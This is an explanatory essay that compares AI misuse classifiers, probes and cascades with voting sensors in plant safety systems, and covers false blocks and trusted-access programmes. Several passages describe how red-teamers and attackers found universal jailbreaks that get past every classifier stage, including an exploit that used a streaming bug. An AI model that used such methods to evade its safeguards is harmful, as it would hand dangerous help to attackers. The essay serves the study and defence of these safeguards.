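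The volume of complaints also depends on more than the number of errors. Anthropic estimated that its hidden safeguard against AI development work would affect about 0.03% of traffic. In the apology that Willison quotes, the company said it chose a hidden safeguard partly because it could target one narrowly, with "very few false positives". The outcry was still enormous, because people objected to the secrecy.

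Complaints are better evidence of the kinds of error a classifier makes. A classifier might block a request for secure code because its margin around hacking is deliberately wide. That margin can't explain blocking "hello!", which something other than the typed text may have triggered. Failing to recognise an exemption is an ordinary software fault. Anthropic could correct errors like the last two without letting through any more dangerous requests, so the argument for a wide margin doesn't justify them.

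### A block that needs no believers

People who favour a wide margin reply that much of this case concerns alarms, whereas an AI classifier works more like an interlock. It sends a flagged request to a weaker model whether or not the user believes the request was dangerous, so *h*, as used above, is always 1. Leaving the decision to people can even make things worse. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012), people searched blurred images for a digit with the help of a red or green cue. They did worse than if they had obeyed the cue every time.

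The reply answers most of the cry-wolf argument, at least for the person whose request is blocked. The argument still applies to human reviewers who read flagged requests, as it does to the ward nurse. The reply also doesn't address the defender who gives up or changes tools, though some of the critics accept that outcome for a while. Suiche told Franceschi-Bicchierai that it was better to catch too many people at launch than too few, and to relax the guardrails over time.

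An automatic safeguard also works only while people leave it in place. Auto GCAS can act without the pilot's trust, but *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* reports that winning that trust depended on keeping false alarms very low. Nurses have sometimes disabled alarms on wearable monitors after finding them exhausting, according to *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*.

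The people who maintain a safeguard can also weaken it by adding exceptions that are each reasonable. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran traced nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of rules for detecting attacks on computers. When a rule produced too many false alarms, its maintainers often added an exclusion, an instruction not to fire in particular circumstances. In November 2021, for example, a maintainer added one line to a rule that detects the theft of passwords from Windows memory, so that it no longer fired for a certain system program.

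Over the nine years, maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times, and an estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years. Any attacker could exploit 64.1% of the exclusions that referred to a file's name or location by choosing the right filename. People dealing with unwanted alerts urgently need to add exclusions, and nobody is responsible for removing them later.

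Developers can respond to complaints about false positives without leaving gaps of this kind. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic loosened its biology safeguards in August by retraining the classifier instead of adding one exception after another.

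## The case for reducing both errors by design

The arguments for a wide safety margin and for rare false alarms are both about where to set a threshold, and moving it reduces one error by increasing the other. Functional-safety engineers, who design automatic shutdown systems for refineries and chemical plants, often change the arrangement of detectors instead. Three sensors that vote by majority can miss fewer emergencies and cause fewer false shutdowns than a single sensor of the same make. Since 2025, Anthropic's researchers have made a similar claim about classifiers, saying that a better combination of checks can stop more attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests.

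### Targets for missed emergencies

Two international standards govern the engineers' work. IEC 61508 covers safety systems that use electronics or software in any industry, and IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Such a system has sensors, a logic unit that evaluates their signals, and a final element such as a shutdown valve. Under both standards, the main measure of such a system is its miss rate, called the probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the average probability that the system fails to act when a dangerous condition arises. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, also interprets PFD as the share of time that the protection is out of action. A value of 0.01 corresponds to about 88 hours a year.

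Safety integrity levels sort systems into four bands by this probability. Iddir, an engineer who specialises in quantifying risk, describes them as "order of magnitude bands of risk reduction".

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 |

In the chart in Engineers Ireland's *Safety integrity levels*, the required level depends on how severe the accident would be, how often people are exposed, whether they could get away, and how likely the event is. A worse hazard therefore requires a lower miss rate, as it does under the threshold rule. But the engineer can achieve that rate by adding a sensor or testing the existing one more often, which doesn't necessarily mean accepting more spurious trips.

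IEC 61511 also requires designers to specify a maximum rate of spurious trips. But neither standard gives a formula for calculating that rate, and according to Ye, safety engineers often overlook it because they are focused on failures on demand.

### Voting among sensors

The most troublesome failures are those nobody notices, such as a pressure sensor stuck at a normal reading. Let λ be the yearly rate of these failures for one sensor, and T the time between the tests that reveal them. If λT is small, the chance that a sensor has failed by time *t* after its last test is about λ*t*. That chance rises steadily from zero to λT just before the next test, so its average is λT/2.

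Now suppose the plant has two sensors and either can trigger a shutdown, which engineers call one-out-of-two voting. The system misses an emergency only if both sensors have failed. The chance of that at time *t* is (λ*t*)², which averages (λT)²/3 over the interval. Squaring the single-sensor average would give (λT)²/4, which is too low because the two sensors' chances of having failed rise together and are highest shortly before a test.

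Under two-out-of-two voting, where both sensors must agree, one failed sensor prevents a shutdown. The chance of that at time *t* is about 2λ*t*, and the average is λT.

Two-out-of-three voting shuts the plant down when any two of three sensors signal danger. It fails to do so if any two are dead. There are three possible pairs, and each contributes (λT)²/3 to the probability of failure, so the total is (λT)².

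Spurious trips need a separate calculation. Let *s* be the number of times a year one sensor falsely signals danger, and let R be its repair time in years. A single sensor causes *s* spurious trips a year. Under one-out-of-two voting, a false signal from either sensor stops the plant, so the rate is 2*s*. Under two-out-of-two voting, false signals still occur at the rate 2*s*, but the plant stops only if the second sensor also gives one before the first is repaired. The chance of that is *s*R, so the trip rate is 2*s*²R. Under two-out-of-three voting, any of the three sensors can give the first false signal, and the plant stops if either of the other two gives one before the repair is finished. The rate is 3*s* × 2*s*R, or 6*s*²R.

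The table shows the results of these formulas for 0.02 unnoticed failures a year, yearly tests, 0.1 false signals a year and a repair time of 24 hours (0.0027 years).

| Arrangement | PFD formula | PFD | Trip formula | Spurious trips a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | λT/2 | 0.01 | *s* | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | (λT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 2*s* | 0.2 |
| Two-out-of-two | λT | 0.02 | 2*s*²R | 0.00005 |
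| Two-out-of-three | (λT)² | 0.0004 | 6*s*²R | 0.00016 |

Adding a second sensor reduces one type of error but increases the other. One-out-of-two voting cuts misses by a factor of 75 but doubles spurious trips, while two-out-of-two voting nearly eliminates spurious trips but doubles misses. Adding a third sensor and using two-out-of-three voting reduces both errors. Compared with a single sensor, it cuts misses by a factor of 25 and spurious trips by a factor of about 600.

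Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, explain the pattern by counting how many faults of each kind a system tolerates. One-out-of-two voting still works with one dead sensor but can't tolerate a false signal, and two-out-of-two voting is the reverse. Two-out-of-three is the smallest arrangement that tolerates one of each.

These results depend on some generous assumptions. A spurious trip rate of 0.00016 a year means one trip in about 6,000 years, which is too rare for any plant to confirm. The trade magazine PTQ's *Q2 2024 Issue* (2024) works through an example with the same λ and T and gets the same four failure probabilities, but it also tells readers not to use the formulas for real designs. Its formula for spurious trips effectively assumes that a false signal from one sensor lasts, on average, half the time between tests. With the rates used here, that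 would give two-out-of-three voting 0.024 trips a year, about 150 times the figure in the table. So the protection against false alarms comes largely from someone noticing the first bad sensor and fixing it the next day.

Repairs can themselves leave a system unprotected. Lundteigen and Rausand give the example of a one-out-of-two system with more reliable sensors and month-long repairs. If staff switch off both sensors whenever they repair one, the repairs add 57 times as much unprotected time as the sensors' unnoticed failures do.

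Voting among sensors also doesn't make the logic unit or valve more reliable. The failure probabilities of the sensors, logic unit and valve roughly add up, so with a single valve whose PFD is 0.01, even the three-sensor system would have a PFD above 0.01. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508-6* (2024) gives fuller formulas that account for repair times, failures that the equipment detects in itself, and failures that disable several sensors at once.

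### Failures with a common cause

The simple formulas multiply probabilities as if each sensor failed for reasons of its own. In practice, a technician may miscalibrate all three sensors on the same afternoon, or they may share a power supply or a design fault. Engineers call these common-cause failures. The usual model assigns a share β of each sensor's failures to causes that affect all of them at once and treats the rest as independent. For two-out-of-three voting, Ye's formulas become

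PFD = ((1 − β)λT)² + βλT/2

spurious trips a year = 6((1 − β)*s*)²R + β*s*

The last term in each formula is what a single sensor would contribute if it failed at β times the normal rate. Voting can't reduce that term because all the votes are wrong together. If 10% of failures have a common cause, the results change as follows.

| Arrangement | PFD, independent | PFD, 10% common cause | Trips a year, independent | Trips a year, 10% common cause |
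|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| One-out-of-two | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Two-out-of-two | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00005 | 0.010 |
| Two-out-of-three | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | 0.00016 | 0.010 |

Under two-out-of-three voting, the tenth of failures that the sensors share now accounts for about three-quarters of the misses and nearly 99% of the spurious trips. Majority voting still reduces both errors compared with a single sensor, but by factors of about eight for misses and ten for spurious trips, instead of 25 and 600. If the sensors were the whole system, these shared failures would lower it from safety integrity level 3 to level 2.

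Adding more sensors of the same kind would hardly help. Requiring two votes out of four would lower the probability of failure on demand (PFD) only from 0.0013 to 0.0010. Making each sensor more reliable reduces the PFD, but common causes then account for a larger share of it. In Lundteigen and Rausand's own two-out-of-three example, where the failure rate is less than half the rate used here, common causes account for about 87% of the PFD.

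Making the sensors different helps more. A plant might measure temperature as well as pressure, buy from two manufacturers, or have different people calibrate the sensors on different days. A low β is hard to demonstrate, though, because failures that hit every sensor at once are rare. IEC 61508 includes a checklist for estimating β for dangerous failures, but Lundteigen and Rausand warn that it may not suit spurious trips, which can have other causes. A jammed valve, for example, may fail to close in an emergency, but the jam won't make it close by accident. ABB's *SIL Methodology Brochure* notes that, besides satisfying the arithmetic, a system must meet the standards' requirements on its architecture and on how well its makers guard against design errors.

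### Two classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's first design of this kind. The design starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of the content a classifier should allow or block. For chemical weapons, the allowed content includes explaining school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the blocked content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

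A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category on both lists. The researchers multiply these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add new model-generated attacks and ordinary harmless text. If a new threat appears, they can edit the rules, generate more examples and retrain the classifier. The list of what is allowed matters as much as the list of what is forbidden, because without it the classifier tends to block harmless questions on the same subjects.

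The researchers used this material to train two classifiers. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the answer as the model writes it and, after each word or word fragment, estimates how likely the finished answer is to be harmful. The system can't undo a decision to stop an answer, so the classifier's highest estimate determines whether the answer is stopped. During training, the researchers therefore gradually shifted to judging the output classifier on its highest estimate so far.

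Either classifier can block an exchange, as in one-out-of-two voting. An attack therefore has to get past both, but a mistake by either one causes a false block. Sharma and colleagues compare the layers to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes are in different places. They replayed a sample of prompts that people had written to attack the system and measured how often each arrangement gave harmful detail.

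| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Model without safety training | about 16% |
| Safety training only | about 14% |
| Safety training and input classifier | 2% |
| Safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because many attackers had changed their questions so much that even an unguarded model gave little harmful detail. The output classifier stopped three-quarters of the attacks that got past the input classifier, so the two classifiers did not simply miss the same attacks.

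Before that comparison, Anthropic had invited people to break a prototype. About 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions, for prizes of up to $15,000. Nobody found a single method that got all ten answers with even half the detail an unguarded model would give. One reported method seemed to succeed at first, but only because a bug in the surrounding software kept sending text to the user briefly after the classifier had flagged it.

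The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its strength came partly from a very strict threshold. The next version is better evidence that design can reduce both errors. The researchers greatly expanded the list of allowed content, added more kinds of training variation, recalibrated the thresholds and switched to a smaller underlying model. Under the same rules, refusals fell to about 1.7% of traffic, and fewer of the recorded attacks succeeded. Changing the threshold alone could not have reduced both errors. However, the comparison favours the new version, because the attackers had written their prompts against the old one.

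The gain came from better training, which is closer to using a better sensor. Voting doesn't explain it, since both versions had two classifiers. In separate experiments that held the false-positive rate fixed, Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and those trained on more data generally caught more attacks. With a new set of rules on chemical weapons, the improved design cut the success rate of machine-generated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% and used 23.7% more computing than the unguarded model.

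### Reading both sides of the exchange

That overhead was one reason for a second design. Another was that further testing had exposed weaknesses in the first, which arose because the output classifier judged the answer without seeing the question. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which checks the user's message and then keeps checking the answer in light of it. This closes a gap that two separate classifiers leave, however good each one is. But the classifier that reads the answers now has to be a larger model, so the safeguard needed 50% more computing than before.

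A two-stage cascade reduced computation because its small first-stage classifier passed only about 10% of traffic to the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, the cascade cut computation by a factor of 5.4.

The cascade resembles two-out-of-two voting, since the system refuses a request only if both stages flag it. In the plant example, that kind of voting doubled the misses. The first stage's very low threshold limits the added misses, and its false flags use only a little extra computing. The plant doesn't have this option when its sensors directly control a valve.

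The final design replaces the small classifier with a probe. As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, at each of its layers. The probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, trained to estimate whether the exchange is harmful. Since the model already computes the activations, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one openly available model needs about 377,000 operations per word or word fragment, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

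A probe can give a high score to a single innocent word, and one high score would be enough to stop an answer. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 consecutive words or fragments during training, so that a brief spike had little effect. They also weighted the training towards the places where the probe gave the highest scores for harm. Without this weighting, it would have learned to give high scores to innocent openings because some of them led to harmful answers.

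In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the probe caught nearly as many attacks as a separate classifier but flagged more harmless scientific questions. Combining the two worked better than using either alone. Averaging two detectors' scores can reduce both errors because their mistakes partly cancel, so the scores of harmless and harmful exchanges overlap less. If both detectors are equally accurate and their errors have correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged error is (1 + ρ)/2 times that of either one. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are independent, but doesn't reduce it if they are identical. Here ρ plays much the same role as β does in a plant.

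Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Adding the probe also improved protection more than adding a second classifier did. These results support the engineers' argument for using different kinds of sensor, even though all the detectors had learned from largely the same examples.

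In the finished system, the probe flagged about 5.5% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic for the second stage, where the combined score determined whether to refuse. The final refusal rate was 0.05%, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the flagged traffic. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% when the system guards Claude Opus 4.

Paid attackers tested all four designs. The table shows how many serious weaknesses they found, meaning attacks that got substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

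| Design | Computing for the safeguard (first design = 100) | Serious weaknesses | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The saving in computing is clear, but the ranking by strength is less certain. If the exchange classifier were no better than the old pair, a gap at least this large would still appear by chance about a quarter of the time. The three newer designs together had eight weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, and their difference from the old pair would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Even that comparison is imperfect, because the questions, the prizes and the models behind the classifiers varied.

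Refusals of live traffic also fell, from 0.073% with the separate classifiers to 0.05% with the final design. The two intermediate designs refused slightly less traffic than the final one, so the last step greatly reduced computation but not false blocks.

### Attackers who search for the gap

The plant formulas are designed for accidental failures, such as all three sensors on a boiler happening to be wrong at the same pressure. An attacker can cause a failure deliberately, by trying different wordings until one gets past every stage.

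Suppose, with invented figures, that each of two stages independently misses 2% of ordinary dangerous requests. Together they miss 0.04%, or one in 2,500. That rate describes people who make no special effort to evade the safeguard. An attacker who keeps trying may find a wording that gets past both stages and can then reuse it. For that wording, the miss rate is close to 100% until the company discovers and fixes the gap. For determined attackers, the useful measures are how much work it takes to find such a wording and how long it keeps working.

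Reuse also undermines a hopeful calculation by Sharma and colleagues, who model a weapons project as a chain of steps with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. The chance of getting detailed answers to all the steps in a ten-step project is then 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model, which they present only as an illustration, assumes that the steps are independent. A universal jailbreak breaks that assumption because the same method works at nearly every step. Anthropic offered its prizes for universal jailbreaks because of this risk of common-cause failure.

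In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to attack a guarded model for a week, with eight levels to pass. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one level. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four people or teams did in the last two days, and one of them used a universal jailbreak.

Experts also found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and a lot of effort. They worked outside Anthropic's prize programme, where paid attackers found no method that got fully detailed answers to all the questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final design in about 1,700 hours of its own prize programme, but this is weak evidence that none exists, because the cascade's programme missed the ones that outside experts found.

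Tests by other organisations support the same conclusion. The British AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute's testers found universal jailbreaks in every system they examined, but that the expert time needed to find one for biological misuse rose 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In July 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for less than $300. So design makes a large difference to the time or money an attack takes, even if nobody can show that any system is unbreakable.

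Anthropic's researchers do not claim that their classifiers stop every jailbreak. They mainly argue that the remaining jailbreaks take far more effort to find. They add that participants in the February test had advantages a real attacker would lack. An automatic grader told them whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could investigate accounts that repeatedly set off the classifiers and retrain the classifiers against new methods.

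Retraining can work quickly, as Anthropic showed in June 2026 after the Amazon report on Fable 5. In the plant formulas, retraining has the same effect as shortening T, the time a fault goes unnoticed. But a plant's tests are designed to reveal dead sensors, whereas Anthropic has to learn of a jailbreak from a researcher's report or its own monitoring. An attacker who intends to use the jailbreak has every reason to keep it secret and avoid triggering the classifiers.

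Another answer is that getting past the classifiers often makes the model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a test of difficult science questions under the conditions that two known jailbreaks impose. Its score fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. A would-be poisoner would have trouble using a model that got half its answers wrong without knowing which half. The researchers find the gap between the two scores worrying, because it suggests that someone could devise a jailbreak that reduces the model's performance less.

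Anthropic also argues that the probe is harder to fool, since an attacker can shape a model's words more easily than its internal activations. This is plausible, and the low correlation between the probe and the separate classifier gives it some support. But the researchers measured that correlation on existing attacks, most of which were made before the probe existed. Once attackers know about the probe, they can search for inputs that fool both it and the classifier, and the correlation on those inputs may be much higher.

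Finally, Anthropic describes Fable 5's classifiers as working alongside safety training, access controls, and later monitoring of how people use the model. Access controls and monitoring fail for different reasons from a classifier that reads text. An investigator who looks at an account's activity over a month may recognise an attack even if every message in it looked harmless. This difference lowers β in a way that a third classifier trained on the same examples could not.

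### Sunlight and welding

The voting formulas also leave out an important source of false positives. They count false signals from faulty sensors, and two sensors rarely break in the same way on the same day. Lundteigen and Rausand add a separate term for "false demands", in which a working sensor responds to something that resembles the hazard. Reflected sunlight can look like fire to a flame detector, and if it triggers one detector, it will probably trigger two identical ones beside it. Lundteigen and Rausand therefore add the full rate of false demands to the total, whatever the voting arrangement. If sunlight set off the detectors once every two years, the plant would have about 0.5 spurious trips a year from that cause, whether it had one detector or three.

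Similar classifiers probably share most of their false blocks, much as sunlight would set off every sensor of the same type in the plant, while a broken sensor would raise a false alarm alone. A majority vote among three similar classifiers would therefore correct little. Adding a different source of information can help, as a heat detector would in the plant. For example, the exchange classifier can detect when an alarming question has led to a harmless answer. Retraining on better examples can also help, and it accounts for most of the reduction in Anthropic's false blocks.

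Lundteigen and Rausand's other example of a false demand is the flame from a welder's torch. The detector correctly responds to a real flame. No arrangement of flame detectors can establish that the welder has permission to be there, so the plant has to get that information from somewhere else. A classifier has the same problem when a penetration tester asks for an exploit.

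## The case for different limits for verified users

People who hold the fourth view think a single threshold for everyone is a mistake, because a penetration tester and an extortionist can ask for the same exploit in the same words. They think the AI company should find out who is asking before it decides what to block, and that a vaccine laboratory that grows dangerous viruses every week should face different limits from an anonymous account opened an hour ago. Programmes that give vetted users looser safeguards are usually called trusted access. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, both had such programmes for cybersecurity and biology.

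### How identity changes the threshold

The threshold rule blocks a request when *p*, the chance that it is dangerous, exceeds a limit set by the costs of the two errors. That chance depends on what the request looks like and on who sends it. Bayes' rule separates the two:

odds of danger after reading the request = odds before reading it × *L*

Here *L* measures how suspicious the request looks. It is the share of dangerous requests that look like this one, divided by the share of harmless requests that do. The odds before reading the request come from the base rate of dangerous requests among people like the sender.

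Suppose allowing a dangerous request is 1,000 times worse than blocking a harmless one, and someone asks for exploit code in words that are 100 times more common among dangerous requests than among harmless ones. The base rates below are invented.

| | Unknown account | Verified security team |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of dangerous requests | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Chance of danger after reading this request | about 1 in 100 | about 1 in 10,000 |
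| Block when the chance exceeds | 1 in 1,001 | 1 in 1,001 |
| Decision | Block | Answer |
| *L* needed for a block | 10 | 1,000 |

The verified team's request can look 100 times more suspicious before a block is worthwhile. If a false block also harms the team ten times as much, the *L* needed for a block rises to 10,000.

Verification doesn't justify removing every limit. If missing a harmful request is a million times worse than blocking a harmless one, the rule blocks even the verified team's requests as soon as they look slightly more suspicious than average. This is a reason to keep blocking help with weapons for everyone, whatever their credentials.

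The calculation also shows how good the vetting has to be. If everyone sends the same number of requests, the odds of danger among approved users equal the odds among applicants, multiplied by the share of dangerous applicants who are approved and divided by the share of honest applicants who are. To cut the odds a hundredfold while approving 90% of honest applicants, a company must approve no more than 0.9% of dangerous ones. That limit may need to be even lower, because attackers have a strong reason to apply, so applicants may be more dangerous as a group than ordinary users.

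### Anthropic's exemptions and verification programmes

Anthropic first granted exemptions by hand. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes how users with a legitimate business need could use a model without the real-time classifiers that block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Staff first checked whether the organisation was legitimate and complied with Anthropic's policies, and how well it protected its systems. In July 2026, Anthropic also said it might exempt rare-disease researchers on its grant programme whose projects could trigger the biology classifiers.

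Anthropic's cybersecurity programme grew out of a more exclusive one. *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in April that partners including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, along with more than 40 other organisations, would get Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that was unusually good at finding software flaws. In a footnote, Anthropic promised a Cyber Verification Program for security professionals whose work would be interrupted by the safeguards on a forthcoming Opus model.

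The programme originally had a single level of access and covered only Opus and Sonnet models. It allowed high-risk dual-use work, such as developing exploits, but not the prohibited category that includes ransomware. On 6 October, Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced three tiers and added Mythos models, which are the most capable at hacking. The rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* are as follows.

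| Tier | Who may apply | What Anthropic asks for | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations with a paid account | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, and basic account security | Malware analysis, incident response, checking that a suspected flaw is real |
| Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | All of that, plus evidence of professional security testing, stricter account security and background checks on staff | Penetration testing, exploit development, building attack tools |
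| Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | All of that, plus authority to test critical systems and a review that involves the US government | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers, and research on the most severe techniques |

To qualify for Red Team Access, an established testing firm can show a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a flaw. A company's own testers need evidence of a security programme, such as an audit certificate or a bug bounty that has paid outsiders for at least a year. They also have to confirm that someone with authority over the target approves each test in advance.

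Every tier still prohibits extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks, damage in the physical world and any request with a stated malicious purpose. Approval changes only the cyber safeguards, so a tester with Specialized Access who asks about virology faces the same biology classifier as before.

Biologists have a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that approved professionals get Claude Mythos 5.1 with safeguards designed for research and development. Anthropic developed the program with the US government and had enrolled only its first participants when it released the model in September. Researchers could apply by the release of Mythos 5.2 in November, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

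### OpenAI's rerouting and the Daybreak tiers

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with the programming model GPT-5.3-Codex. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026) gives "find vulnerabilities in my code" as an example of a request that could come from a defender or an attacker. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could ask for access for a whole team.

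The launch of GPT-5.3-Codex also showed that a false positive can affect an account as well as a request. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability under its own safety framework. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes automated classifiers that looked for suspicious activity and sent high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, a model with weaker hacking skills. Some of these checks applied to accounts, and affected users could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by joining the trusted access programme. A user flagged by mistake might therefore have to prove their identity to correct the error.

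OpenAI acknowledged that the system might flag legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic", but a small share of traffic can come from a larger share of users, especially if a flag stays on an account across requests. At first, only a test version of the command-line tool displayed notices of rerouting, although developers could see in their request logs which model had responded. OpenAI promised notices in its other products within days. It also planned to replace account-level checks with request-level checks in most cases and said it wanted very few users to need the programme.

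The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's set of security products, and has two tiers. OpenAI offers Daybreak Blue to individuals and organisations for defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red is for approved organisations that carry out advanced security assessments and vulnerability research.

The tiers also cover different models. Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and some earlier models, but in most cases leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6 Astra, a more capable model. Red reduces refusals on Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and adds a specialised model, GPT-5.6 Cyber. The strongest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires further approval. An independent researcher can therefore pass every check open to individuals and still get only the standard version of OpenAI's best model.

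After approval, the looser safeguards don't apply until an administrator enables them and the user selects them for a request, so ordinary work stays under the standard limits. Neither tier permits work on systems the user isn't authorized to test, and approved users can't pass their access on to customers.

OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to selected institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety, security controls and planned research. For approved institutions, its models may give more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still block help with making weapons. Researchers have to request an application through an account representative, so a small laboratory without a contract can't apply.

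### Stricter limits for suspicious accounts

The same calculation can justify a tighter threshold. If one in 100 requests from an account is dangerous, the classifier in the example should block anything with an *L* above about 0.1, including some requests that look considerably more innocent than average.

OpenAI built a version of this into GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company trained the model with a movable refusal boundary, so that Astra refuses a wider range of dual-use requests from users OpenAI has flagged as potentially high risk. *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that OpenAI's monitoring uses more context for these users, which may expose an attack split into innocent-looking pieces.

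But a penetration tester's history may look much like an attacker's, and the two announcements don't explain how OpenAI rates accounts or how a user can challenge a rating. A rating may also count the same evidence twice. If a false positive raises an account's risk rating, and the higher rating makes further false positives more likely, the rating can keep rising even though the user's behavior hasn't changed. Whether this happens depends on how much weight the rating gives to earlier flags.

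OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it intended in the long run. It first gave a small group of testers advanced cyber access and planned to extend that access through Daybreak Blue. According to its later help pages, OpenAI is still working to bring reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

### Waiting, documents and stored conversations

Applicants have to wait while a company checks them. Anthropic's target for the original programme was two business days, and in October it was seven. The newer rules set a target of two days for Defense Access decisions and two weeks for Red Team Access, but Anthropic says Red Team Access reviews are taking longer because of high demand. Specialized Access has no target. These figures are targets, not measured waiting times, and neither Anthropic's rules nor OpenAI's include an approval rate.

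Two days is a long wait for a programmer who has just found malware on a company laptop, though not for a security team that applies before it needs help. Anthropic reduces the problem by giving applicants for the higher tiers any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request. Rejected applicants can apply again after seven days.

Vetting can make the same two errors as a classifier, turning away honest people and approving dangerous ones. Anthropic said in *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* that it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake. Approved users can still run into false blocks. After OpenAI discovered a fault in its verification process, it removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue users and asked them to apply again, with no guarantee of approval.

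Some people, like the engineer who took a flaw to GLM 5.3, don't want to hand over identity documents. Anthropic asks individuals for a government photo ID and may ask for a live selfie, which an outside company, Persona, checks. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm who someone is. That may reassure people who worry about marketing, but it doesn't help a researcher who works under a pseudonym and doesn't want any company to have a record linking the pseudonym to their real name.

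For businesses, the harder condition is often data retention. Some have an agreement for zero data retention, under which the AI company doesn't keep their prompts and answers. A security team has good reason to want one, because its conversations may describe flaws that nobody has fixed. But Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case*, an early application form, excluded organisations with such an agreement. They could later set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026), from the French trade publication LeMagIT, describes the exchange as closer surveillance in return for access without the filters.

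In *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the consultancy Forrester raises a related worry about Anthropic keeping Mythos conversations for 30 days. Forrester notes that a White House order on sharing new models with the government uses the same period, and argues that safety monitoring is now close to "potential government visibility". The match is weak evidence, since the order concerns models before their release and not customers' conversations. Still, a company that stores conversations could be made to hand them over.

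Defenders of retention reply that a looser classifier makes later monitoring more important, and that reviewers need stored conversations to do it. Anthropic has since offered a compromise. Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep it for internal work, and a planned system called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards will store the data on infrastructure the customer controls. By default, the customer will also carry out any human review. This protects the customer's secrets but would do little to stop misuse by the people running the organisation.

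### Who gets left out

Individuals can apply only for the lowest tier at either company, which shuts out independent researchers who develop exploits to report flaws. Small firms also have a harder time qualifying, because a testing firm without a recognised accreditation or a recent public credit must be at least a year old, employ two certified testers and show a recent piece of client work.

Location can matter as much as competence. At its release, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations, although Anthropic was working with the government to add domestic and international partners. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* rules lists two grounds for refusal that an honest researcher can't remove by sending better documents: the applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could force the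 organisation to share its access. The rules also call for more caution towards organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

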